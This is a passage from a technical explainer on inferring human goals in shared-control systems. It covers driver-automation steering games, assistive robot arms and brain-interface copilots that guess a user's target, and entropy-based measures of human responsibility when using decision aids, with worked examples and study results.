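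If the record contained only the combined torque, the code would help separate the two commands, because it would supply the automation's gains and let the analyst subtract its contribution. Once both command channels are available, the code establishes what the automation's designers programmed it to minimize but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the driver's goals.

We also can't tell from the weights alone whether the driver or the automation "cared more" about staying in the lane. Multiplying all of one party's weights by any positive number, while leaving the other's unchanged, doesn't affect how either behaves. In the example, the automation's lane weight is 3.0 and the driver's is 1.0. If we multiply all the driver's weights by ten, the driver's lane weight becomes 10.0, but the car drives just as before.

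Ratios within one party's cost do have a meaning. The driver's true lane weight is half the weight on the driver's own torque, while the automation's is six times the weight on its own. One could say that the automation trades more torque for the same improvement in lane position. But this compares only torque, and a newton-meter from a motor isn't the same sacrifice as one from a tired arm. The analyst also can't recover even these ratios from the gains without some way to shrink the solution set.

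### Changing the automation

An experiment could narrow the set of possible weights. If the engineers change the automation's gains and the driver adapts while keeping the same goals, the driver's new gains provide two more equations for the same unknown weights.

If the automation is switched off, the first two drivers in the table above, with r = 0 and r = 0.25, each steer alone, and the lane equation reduces to q₁ = k₁². The first driver should increase the lane gain from 0.35 to 1.29 newton-meters per meter, and the second only to 0.70. A test drive might well detect a difference of that size. Weakening the automation instead of switching it off would also distinguish the two drivers.

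Some of the eight weights would stay hidden however often the engineers changed the settings. Consider the weight on lane error times heading error. Since y' = 20ψ, the product yψ equals yy'/20, which is the rate of change of y²/40. If the car starts at a distance y(0) from the center and eventually settles there, the total of yψ over the whole drive is

0 − y(0)²/40

This depends only on where the car started, so no steering rule can change it. A driver who puts a large weight on this term will steer exactly like one who puts none on it. Heading error times steering angle drops out for the same reason, because δ is proportional to the rate of change of ψ. But the total of lane error times steering angle equals −2.7 times the total of ψ², plus a constant, so that term's weight can't be distinguished from part of the heading weight.

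That leaves five combinations of weights that matter, or four once the scale is fixed. Two settings of the automation can supply the four equations, provided that its reaction to lane error differs between them. The terms that drop out are not needed to predict steering in this car, but they matter for describing the driver's motives, since the equations cannot distinguish a driver who has the preference such a term represents from one who does not.

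The weak point is the assumption that the driver's goals stay fixed. Varga argues that engineers choose the automation's cost function to suit the human's, but the human's then changes with the automation's, and calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. If a driver relaxes about lane position because a stronger system has been fitted, the extra equations describe a new set of weights instead of narrowing the old one. As in the bicycle test, the driver also has to know about the change. An experimenter can ensure this with an explanation and some practice, but ruling out a shift in goals from steering data alone would be harder.

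### Studies with people

Most of the evidence above comes from simulations, in which the players are programmed to minimize quadratic costs. Inga Charaja, lead author of the 2019 paper, tested the methods on people in the dissertation *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior* (2020). Fifty-two participants worked in 26 pairs, with no automation involved. Each person had a steering wheel, and motors linked the two wheels so that they turned almost as one. The partners had to make a marker on the screen follow a target. A curtain separated them, and they were not allowed to talk.

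The analysis used four seconds from each run, during which the target jumped between fixed positions. It assumed diagonal costs, with weights on the errors in angle and speed and on each person's own torque. Inga Charaja compared three ways of estimating the weights:

- The equilibrium method finds the weights that come closest to satisfying the equilibrium equations. It took 0.04 seconds per pair.
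- The likelihood method finds the weights that make the recorded movements most probable. It took 4.6 seconds.
- The direct method tries out candidate weights, solves the game for each, and keeps those whose movements best match the recording. It took almost five minutes.

In an earlier simulation with three players, all three methods recovered the true weights almost perfectly from clean data. With the heaviest noise tested, their average errors were between 11 and 19 percent. The fits were much worse with real people. On a normalized measure of total error in the wheels' movement, the medians were 127 for the equilibrium method, 101 for the likelihood method and 90 for the direct method. All three generally described the movement of the wheels better than the torques that each person applied, which makes it harder to separate the two people because the torques are where they differ.

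For several pairs, none of the methods could explain even the movement. In one pair, a participant pushed away from the target for part of the recording, and the partner had to compensate. A cost function that rewards following the target cannot account for this. Inga Charaja suggests that such participants partly disobeyed the instructions, and suspects that the model of the linked wheels was too crude. The dissertation concludes that the equilibrium assumption may be reasonable in some situations, but that the system and its model were too inaccurate to support reliable conclusions about how people cooperate.

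Even a good fit would not have shown that the estimated costs were correct. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the only test was whether the estimated costs reproduced the recorded movements. The steering example shows that a cost can pass this test and still be very wrong.

Varga extended the approach by running the 2019 method while a person was working. The operator controls the arm of a road maintenance vehicle with a joystick while the automation steers the vehicle. The software repeatedly estimates the operator's gains, infers a cost function from them, and adjusts the automation accordingly. In a simulation, the operator's main weight fell from 50 to 0.5 halfway through, and the adaptive system then followed the arm's intended path with about a tenth of the error of a fixed one. A trial with a human operator on a simulator also showed better tracking, but Varga gives no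 number of participants and describes a larger study as future work. *Limited Information Shared Control*, which uses related game models to design the automation when some measurements are missing, reports a study with sixteen test subjects. That study supports the practical value of such designs more than the accuracy of any inferred goal.

Varga gives fatigue, dusk and fog as possible reasons for the simulated operator's change, but none of these needs to alter what an operator wants. An operator in fog may care about the path as much as ever but see it less well, which is a change in the planner. The software records it as a change in the cost because the cost is the only part of its model that can vary. This hardly matters for the automation, since the operator needs more help either way, but it would mislead an investigator who took the fitted weight as evidence that the operator had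 stopped caring.

### Drivers who do not reason to equilibrium

The equilibrium assumption is demanding because a driver would have to know how the automation reacts and work out the best response to it. A level-k model instead assumes a limited number of reasoning steps. At the lowest level, the driver acts as if the automation weren't there. The automation then responds optimally to that driver, the driver at the next level responds to that automation, and so on. With enough steps, their rules may approach the equilibrium, but the model allows drivers to stop earlier.

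The number of steps can greatly change the inferred goals. If the driver in the steering example ignored the automation, the same two gains would imply a lane weight of 0.13 and a heading weight of about −15, compared with 1.66 and 22.9 for a driver who responds to the automation but has no concern for its effort. An analyst who requires diagonal, nonnegative weights could therefore rule out that this driver ignored the automation. The bicycle example offered no such check, because the weight was positive whatever the rider believed.

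Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use such a model to adapt a robot's assistance. They calculate five candidate rules for how the human acts in advance. During the task, the robot's software compares the actual movement with the movement each rule predicts, and assigns more probability to the rules that predicted it well. The software needs an accurate model of the system and a record of the robot's commands, but it doesn't need to measure the human's input separately.

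In one test, the estimated probabilities came close to the true ones within eight seconds for three types of simulated human. The simulated humans drew their behavior from the same five candidates that the software was choosing between, so the test does not show whether real people resemble any of them. The method also assumes that the goal of the task is known and fixed and infers how the person reasons, whereas an inverse game assumes a way of reasoning and infers the goal. The ambiguity between goal and reasoning therefore remains, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues don't claim to have removed it.

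Another 2026 paper, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues), models the first few seconds after a car hands control back to its driver, when an equilibrium seems especially unlikely. It models a single driver rather than a game, and gives the driver three limitations: uncertain perception of distances, a delay before acting, and looming aversion, a strong reaction to objects that rapidly grow larger in view. The software updates its estimates of these limitations from the driver's steering and pedal movements.

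In a study with 41 people, the adaptive model detected more of the hazardous takeovers than versions without adaptation, and warned of them earlier. Its estimates also changed in line with eye-tracking measurements. This supports the model better than a close match to the car's path would, because eye movements provide evidence about the driver that is separate from the steering record.

Whoever builds the model still has to decide what counts as a limitation and what counts as a goal. Perceptual noise affects what the simulated driver sees, and the delay affects when the driver acts, but looming aversion is a penalty in the reward the driver tries to maximize, with a weight like the one on lane error. Sun and colleagues class it as a cognitive constraint, though someone else could say the same driver has an unusually strong wish to avoid a collision.

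## A robot arm or brain interface that guesses the user's target

Designers of assistive robot arms usually work with a short list of goals, whereas an analyst of lane keeping has to choose among infinitely many cost functions. A person with a motor impairment steers the arm with a joystick, and the possible goals are the objects on the table. The software guesses from the joystick input which object the person wants and helps the arm reach it. Engineers call this shared autonomy. The software acts on its guess while the arm is still moving, so a wrong guess affects what happens next, including the evidence for later guesses.

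### From the joystick to the arm

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, describe each step for an arm of this kind. Suppose there are two cups, A and B, and let P(g) be the probability the software gives to cup g. Thirty times a second, the software reads the user's input u and applies Bayes' rule:

new P(g) ∝ P(u | g) × old P(g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(u | g) is the probability that someone who wanted cup g would give this input, so the software needs a model of the user. The usual choice is a noisily rational user:

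P(u | g) ∝ exp(β × (progress toward g − effort))

Progress is how much closer the input would bring the hand to the cup. A user of this kind usually pushes in a sensible direction. Mistakes are rare when β is large, but when β = 0 the user pushes at random and the input gives no information about the target.

Suppose β is 1.1 per centimeter, the cups stand symmetrically, and a push would bring the hand 2 cm closer to cup A but only 1 cm closer to cup B. The push takes the same effort whichever cup the user wants, so effort cancels out of the comparison. The push is then e^1.1, or about 3, times as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. If the software started at 50–50, it now gives A a probability of 75 percent.

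The robot next proposes a movement r of its own, normally toward the most probable cup. A blending rule combines it with the user's input:

executed movement = w u + (1 − w) r

In the system Liu and colleagues built, the user's share of the blend, w, starts at 0.6 and falls toward 0.2 as the software becomes more confident and the hand gets closer to the cup. At 90 percent confidence, with the hand a little under half the workspace away from the cup, w is 0.45. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely. The paper describes the starting value as "full user control", but it gives the robot 40 percent of the blend even when the software has little idea what the user wants.

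In this setup, the robot's only objective is its estimate of the user's objective. If the estimate is wrong, the arm may move directly toward a cup the user doesn't want.

### Counting the robot's movement as the user's choice

Now suppose the user pushes straight ahead, between the cups. Someone who wanted A would be as likely to do this as someone who wanted B, so the probabilities should stay at 50–50. But the robot steers the hand toward cup A, perhaps because its software breaks ties in favor of the first object on the list.

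If the software treats the hand's movement as the user's choice, it counts movement the robot produced as evidence that the user wants A. Suppose each such movement is three times as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who doesn't.

| Step | Probability of A, using the joystick input | Probability of A, using the executed movement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
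| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 96% |

After two steps the odds are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, and the software assigns a 90 percent probability to a goal the user never expressed. The blending rule then gives the robot a larger share of control, so the hand veers further. The hand's path alone would look like a deliberate reach for cup A.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, trace this mistake to a common way of saving computing time, which is to compare only the hand's starting and current positions. This works when the user alone has moved the hand, but with assistance it creates what they call positive feedback. They instead calculate the probabilities from the user's inputs and leave out the robot's actions. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, restrict the evidence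 in the same way, so that the robot cannot "convince itself of the human's goal".

An investigator needs the same separation, so the log must include the user's command channel, here the joystick input. The hand can even move away from the cup the user is pushing toward. If the user pushes sideways toward B at 1 cm per second, the robot pushes toward A at 3 cm per second, and w is 0.6, the hand moves toward A at 0.6 cm per second. An investigator could subtract the robot's part afterward only with a record of both r and w at every moment.

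### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending usually depends on a single best guess, so the robot can't help much until one goal stands out. When people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food, Javdani and colleagues found that a method of this type assisted only 31 percent of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to start. Blending can also combine two good plans into a bad one. If the user steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, the averaged motion goes straight into the glass.

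Their alternative, hindsight optimization, evaluates each possible movement against every goal. The software estimates the cost that would remain after the movement if the user wanted A and if the user wanted B. It averages the two, weighted by the current probabilities, and picks the movement with the lowest average. The name refers to the simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known at the next step.

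Suppose moving straight ahead reduces the remaining cost by 3 units whichever cup the user wants. Veering toward A reduces it by 4 units if the user wants A and by 1 if the user wants B. If p is the probability that the user wants A, veering saves 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p. This exceeds 3 only when p is above two thirds. When the two cups are equally likely, the arm goes straight ahead, which helps the user without favoring either cup.

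In both the grasping and feeding tasks, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using the new method than using blending. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no clear preference for the simpler grasping task.

Both approaches need a list of possible goals. The probabilities over that list add up to 1, so if the user wants a sugar bowl that is behind cup A but not on the list, every push toward the bowl raises the probability assigned to the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead learns tasks from repetition, such as opening the same fridge every day. A separate network checks whether the current input resembles anything from earlier sessions, and if it doesn't, the robot hands control back to the user.

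*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) had already shown that a system could assist without a list of goals or a model of the user. Its neural network uses the state of the task and the user's input to estimate how well each possible action would turn out. The network learns to do this from general rules, such as avoiding crashes, and from a signal of whether the task succeeded. The system discards actions with low estimates and carries out the remaining action closest to the user's.

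Twelve people tried this assistance in a video game about landing a spacecraft, and four used it to fly a real quadrotor. It led to more successful landings and fewer crashes. But its mistakes would be harder to investigate. A Bayesian system can store its probability for each cup at each moment, which shows when it began to favor the wrong one. In the network, anything like a guess about the goal is implicit in the weights.

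### Two systems from 2026

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that uses the operator's gaze as well as movement. The system divides control according to entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the operator's goal that is highest when all goals are equally probable and zero when one is certain. The human has full control at maximum entropy, and the robot's share grows as entropy falls.

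Twenty participants used an Xbox controller to pick three items out of a container in a set order. Genua and colleagues compared their method with two others. The threshold method was given the target in advance but helped only once the hand was close to it. The distance method weighted every possible target by its distance.

| Average result | Gaze and entropy | Threshold | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
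| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path of the hand | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The last row is interesting because the robot's average share of control was 0.68 with the entropy method and 0.23 with the threshold method, yet people felt about equally in control with both. People's memory of how much control they had is therefore poor evidence of how much of the movement they commanded.

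The speed advantage is large, but only the new method used gaze, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from gaze and how much from sharing control gradually. The software took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90 percent confidence in a target. The 90 percent is the software's own confidence, not the share of its guesses that were right.

It is also somewhat unclear what the confidence is based on. Genua and colleagues describe the movement evidence as "robot arm motion" in one place and "directional control input" in another. If the software uses the arm's motion, it counts its own assistance as evidence of the user's target, as in the example with the cups. Gaze is a partial safeguard because it comes from the person, but people may also look where the arm is already going.

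Liu and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, which is that the user can't see what the robot has inferred. When two objects stand close together, the shortest paths to them look much alike. Their robot takes a slightly exaggerated path that would be an unlikely route to the other object.

Liu and colleagues paused a simulation halfway and asked 20 participants which goal the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two goals. With the exaggerated movement, they were right at least 96 percent of the time. In a second study, 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. The exaggerated movement reduced their joystick input by 27 percent but lengthened the task by 12 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot assigns high confidence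 to the wrong goal, but they suspect that users could find it harder to ignore an exaggerated movement toward the wrong box.

### How assistance changes the input

The 27 percent reduction also shows that raw input is limited evidence of what a user wants. The same people reached for randomly assigned boxes in both conditions, so there is no reason to think they wanted the boxes less when the robot moved more clearly. They pushed less because they could see that the robot had identified their target. A joystick log records how someone responded to the assistance, and a long stretch without input might come from a user who is satisfied, exhausted or no longer paying attention.

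Some methods treat such inaction as evidence. In Javdani and colleagues' model, a cup becomes a more probable target when the hand stays near it, because a user who wanted the other cup would probably move away. This is reasonable if moving away is easy, but inaction is much weaker evidence if the robot carried the hand there and the user found it tiring to push back.

Assistance can also change the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues assume that it doesn't, but they describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which each user has an adaptability, the probability that the user will switch goals in response to the robot's actions. The robot estimates this probability during the task. Researchers call this two-way process human-robot mutual adaptation. It resembles the steering games, except that the person may give up the original goal.

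Suppose people push toward the cup they want 90 percent of the time. The arm has already set off toward A, and the user now pushes toward A as well. If users ignore what the robot does, the probability that this user wanted A from the start is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose half of those who wanted B go along with the robot and push as if they had wanted A. Someone who wanted B then pushes toward A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the result becomes

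0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

The input is identical in the two calculations, and the log is free of any robot movement. What differs is how readily the analyst thinks people give way. A user who gave way may also want cup A by now, so it matters whether one is asking about the goal at the start or at the end. (Chat assistants may change what people want over much longer periods.)

The best evidence of the original goal is therefore what the user did before the robot first moved, so the log needs accurate times for both parties' actions as well as the input itself. A designer could also create better evidence by bringing the hand to a spot where people who want A and people who want B would push in clearly different directions, similar to the excitation in the pilot experiments. Hindsight optimization never does this deliberately because it assumes the goal is about to become known anyway. Javdani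 and colleagues see that as an advantage for the user, since earlier work suggests people get frustrated when a system keeps treating them as a source of answers.

### Why more input cannot settle the goal

Even a complete record of unassisted input leads to a goal only through a model of the user. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on that model. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is like a cost function except that higher numbers are better, and a planner p that turns the reward into behavior:

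p(R) = π

Here π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. The analyst is assumed to know π perfectly, so further observation would not help, but they still have to work out p and R.

Any reward function fits if the planner produces π whatever reward it receives. That planner sounds contrived, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not help. They give three degenerate pairs, which fit perfectly but explain nothing. For a user who pushes toward cup A, they would be:

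- The user wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces these pushes regardless.
- The user wants to make exactly these pushes. Each push earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the planner takes whatever pays best at that moment.
- The user wants to avoid making these pushes. Each one earns −1, anything else earns 0, and the planner always takes whatever pays worst.

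Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can apply the planner to the reward to produce the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each degenerate pair is close to this minimum because it consists of the behavior plus a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation has to describe both what the person values and how their reasoning goes wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a longer program.

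Starting from a sensible pair of reward and planner, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behavior stays the same, and the program grows by almost nothing. So a user who wants cup A and is fairly good at reaching for it is about as simple to describe as one who hates cup A and is reliably terrible at avoiding it.

The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal and argue that they hold for any reasonable language. The basic ambiguity does not depend on the language.

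They answer that the analyst must make normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. People seem to do this all the time. They often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which would be impossible if they shared no such assumptions.

One such assumption is that the user is noisily rational. It rules out a person who always pushes away from the cup they want, which seems fair for a robot arm. But it handles errors badly when they always go the same way. If a weak wrist pulls the joystick toward cup A on every push, and each push counts as 3 to 1 evidence for A, then two pushes give 90 percent confidence in A. This is the same wrong answer as in the double-counting example, even though the software used only raw input.

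A therapist could correct this by asking the user to reach for named cups and measuring the pull. This also relies on an outside assumption, that the user understood the request and tried to follow it, but few people would dispute it. The theorem is a much bigger obstacle when nobody can give the person a known goal, or when the analyst and the person disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### When the command comes from a decoder

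Unlike a joystick, which measures a physical push, a brain-computer interface has to estimate the movement the user intends. In 2025, Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which an AI copilot helped people control a cursor and a robot arm through electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the engineering school's own account, describes a cap that picks up the signals, a decoder that turns them into movements, and a camera-based AI system that infers what the user intends and helps them do it.

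Three participants without motor impairments and one paralyzed from the waist down did two tasks. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used the robot arm to move four blocks to designated positions. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralyzed participant finished the arm task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete it without. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the rate of reaching cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold for the paralyzed participant, whose success rate with the assisted arm was 93 percent.

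These are big gains for a system that needs no surgery, but the study was very small. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls it a preliminary proof of concept and points out that it had one patient and no control group. The tasks were also not meant to resemble daily life.

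The participant could not do the task alone, so the copilot was necessary, but the 93 percent success rate doesn't show how much the participant's brain signals contributed to choosing the right block. Researchers could test this by replacing those signals with ones recorded during a different trial and measuring how often the arm still moved the right block to the right place. The more often it did, the less the success rate would reveal about what the participant was trying to do.

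The decoder also complicates the inference. According to the review, a neural network extracts features from the EEG and passes them to a Kalman filter, which predicts the next movement from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction using the new signal. This smooths out noise, but it also means that successive commands are no longer independent. If each decoded command favors target A by 3 to 1, two independent commands would justify 90 percent confidence in A. But if the second command is mostly carried over from the first, multiplying the odds counts the same brain activity twice, and the right figure is much closer to 75 percent.

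Decoders may also have a built-in assumption about goals. To adjust a decoder, engineers need to know what the user intended at each moment, which nobody can observe directly. Nuyujukian, Albites Sanabria and colleagues (2018), who worked with implanted electrodes in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, assumed that the user intended to move straight to the target. This is sensible when the experimenter has set the target, but it means that the resulting "raw" command already reflects a simple model of planning, in which people head directly for what they want.

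In *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework for Brain-to-Robot Hand Motion Decoding* (2026), the AI contributes even earlier. Its copilot re-evaluates and refines the decoded points, and the resulting path drives a simulated robot arm. A log that started with the refined points would attribute the copilot's corrections to the user. A brain interface's log therefore has to include the EEG and the decoder's settings at the time. The decoder in the UCLA study adapted during use, so the same brain signal could produce a different command later.

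### Intervening only when every goal agrees

Kao's group had earlier proposed a copilot that does not need to decide which goal the user has. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, call it Interventional Diffusion Assistance. At each step the user (the pilot) chooses an action and the copilot suggests another. The software then compares the two for every possible goal and calculates

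score = (goals for which the copilot's action is better − goals for which it is worse) / all goals

The copilot's action replaces the user's only if the score is exactly 1. If the user pushes toward cup B and the copilot suggests moving toward A, the suggestion is better for one goal and worse for the other, so the score is 0 and the user's push goes through. If the user is about to drive the hand into the table, a suggestion to lift it is better for both goals, so the score is 1 and the copilot's action is used. With a hundred possible goals, one goal that favors the user's action lowers the score to 0.98 and blocks the intervention.

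McMahan and colleagues prove that the rule does no worse than the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and no worse than the copilot alone when the pilot is nearly as bad as possible. Most people fall between these extremes. In tests on the lunar-landing game, eight participants controlled the craft better with this rule. They also reported more autonomy than with an always-active copilot, and preferred the rule to both that copilot and flying alone.

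The rule also makes command much easier to trace. Each executed action is entirely the user's or entirely the copilot's, so one extra bit per step can record whose it was. The arm's movement toward cup A never raises the software's confidence that cup A is the target. But people may still adapt to the interventions, and the copilot's suggestions depend partly on what the user just did.

Whether an action is "better" depends on value estimates from a simulated expert that could see the goal. These estimates are calculated as if the expert will also make all the later moves. The software might therefore rate a risky action as acceptable because an expert could recover from it, even though this particular user could not.

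An incomplete list of goals can lead to errors here too. Suppose someone wants to press the robot's hand against the table to hold down a sheet of paper, but the software's list includes only the two cups. Pushing down is a poor way to reach either cup, so the copilot lifts the hand. The log would correctly attribute the lift to the copilot and show the user repeatedly pushing down. An analyst using the same list would probably attribute the pushing to poor control.

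## A person who accepts or overrules a decision aid

A decision aid gives advice, such as "this scan shows pneumonia" or "this part is defective", and leaves the action to a person. Every command in the log therefore comes from the person. The person's contribution to the decision is much less clear, because they may have approved any given piece of advice without evaluating it.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to quantify the person's contribution. Their model measures causal responsibility, or how much the outcome depended on that contribution, not blame or legal liability.

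### The part the aid does not explain

The model uses entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. For a decision X, it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is how often the person chooses x. The unit is the bit. A person who says yes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a person who always says yes has an entropy of 0, because their next answer is never in doubt. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Y.

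Douer and Meyer define the human share of an outcome Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The Ys cover everything the automation does: its measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The human share is the fraction of the outcome's uncertainty that they leave unexplained. If the aid only answers yes or no and the person has the last word, the formula becomes

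human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here X is the person's decision, Y is the aid's advice, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. (Two later papers on the model misprint the last expression, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y).)

Suppose the aid says yes half the time, and the person agrees with 90 percent of its yeses and 90 percent of its noes. The person then also says yes half the time, so H(X) = 1. Someone who knows the advice still can't be sure whether this is one of the cases in which the person disagrees:

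H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The human share is 0.47 when the person overrules the aid in one case in ten, and it falls to 0.08 when they overrule it in one case in a hundred. A share of 0.47 therefore does not mean that the person decided 47 percent of the cases.

### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also predict the share from the abilities of the person and the aid, using signal detection theory, in which a detector takes a reading that tends to be higher when a signal is present. The detector's sensitivity, d′, is the difference between its average readings with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations. It reports a signal when the reading exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. Douer and Meyer assume that the person knows how good the aid is and combines its advice with their own reading in the best possible way.

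Under these assumptions, the human share falls as the aid gets better and rises as the person gets better. In Douer and Meyer's main numerical example, it is below 20 percent once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the person. Their example is a weapon that picks out targets. In one design the operator must authorize each attack, and in the other the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. Both designs give the operator the same share if one ignores the time pressure.

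The user's share also depends on goals. If the aid's designers worry much more about missed signals than the user does, the aid will raise many alarms that the user considers unnecessary. The user should then rely more on their own judgment, even if the aid is the better detector. A large user share can therefore come from a difference in goals or from the user's superior skill, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

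### Computed, measured and felt contributions

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on students in two experiments. The students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be taller. A red or green square showed the aid's classification. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student judged 100 items with each of two aids.

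The first experiment had 60 participants. For half of them, the heights of good and defective items overlapped a lot (d′ = 1), and for the other half they overlapped less (d′ = 2.3). The second experiment had 30 participants, all with d′ = 1. One of their aids was very cautious. It caught 99.6 percent of the defects but also flagged 65 percent of the good items.

| Person's d′ | Aid | Computed share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
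|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d′ = 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | d′ = 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ = 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | d′ = 2.3, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the computed shares correlate with the measured shares at 0.98, and the measured shares correlate with the felt contributions at 0.94. These results strongly support the order of the predictions. They support the size of the predictions less strongly, because when the computed share differs by ten points between two rows, the measured share typically differs by only about six.

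The largest gap occurred when people with poor information used a good aid. They should have contributed 12 percent but contributed more than 40, and this made their decisions worse. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the colored square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability. A high human share may therefore just mean that someone overruled good advice.

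The felt contributions come from three questions about how much people had used the aid, how much they had relied on it, and whether they could have done as well without it. These questions are about contribution more than guilt. People's answers depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on their measured share.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked more directly about moral responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone and had to choose an action in each of ten critical situations. A decision aid left six, four, two or one of the six actions available. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two, four and six did not differ significantly.

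Ignoring the option to reject every action, a choice could have at most 2.6 bits of entropy with six actions, 2 with four, 1 with two and 0 with one. Felt responsibility did not follow this gradual decline. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this by giving people a pseudo-choice. Someone who has to choose between two actions may feel responsible for a crash that neither could have prevented.

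### A computed share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. An alarm tells the control-room operator that a milk tank is empty, and the operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Washing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while checking a tank that is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production.

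The alarm is right 99.975 percent of the time, and operators estimate that they remember a tank's state correctly 90 percent of the time. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk in the tank, the alarm is 99.8 percent likely to be right. In that case, checking would cost about 748 shekels on average and washing about 11, so the best policy is always to wash. Under that policy, the alarm completely determines the action, so H(X | Y) and the operator's share are both zero.

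Douer and colleagues then described to five employees a case in which an operator followed a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 liters of milk. The control-room operator among the five assigned the operator in the case little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held that operator responsible for the loss. The researchers acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal.

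The managers' judgment may still have been reasonable. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours, so the alarm was very likely false. The managers said the operator should have consulted the supervisor. The computed share of zero describes a sensible policy averaged over all alarms, while the managers were judging the operator's response to this one.

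### Measures for a single decision

Entropy is calculated from many decisions, so it cannot be calculated from one accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for a single event: the person's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the action was.

In their example, 20 percent of cases are signals. The aid reports a signal, the person's own reading points strongly the other way, and the person overrules the aid. There was a signal after all. The analyst first calculates three probabilities that a signal was present:

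- from the aid's report alone, 72 percent
- from the person's reading alone, 1 percent
- from both together, 8 percent

The combined estimate is much closer to the person's. On a standard scale of distance between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon distance, it is 0.58 from the aid's estimate and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share of the information is

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) = 79%

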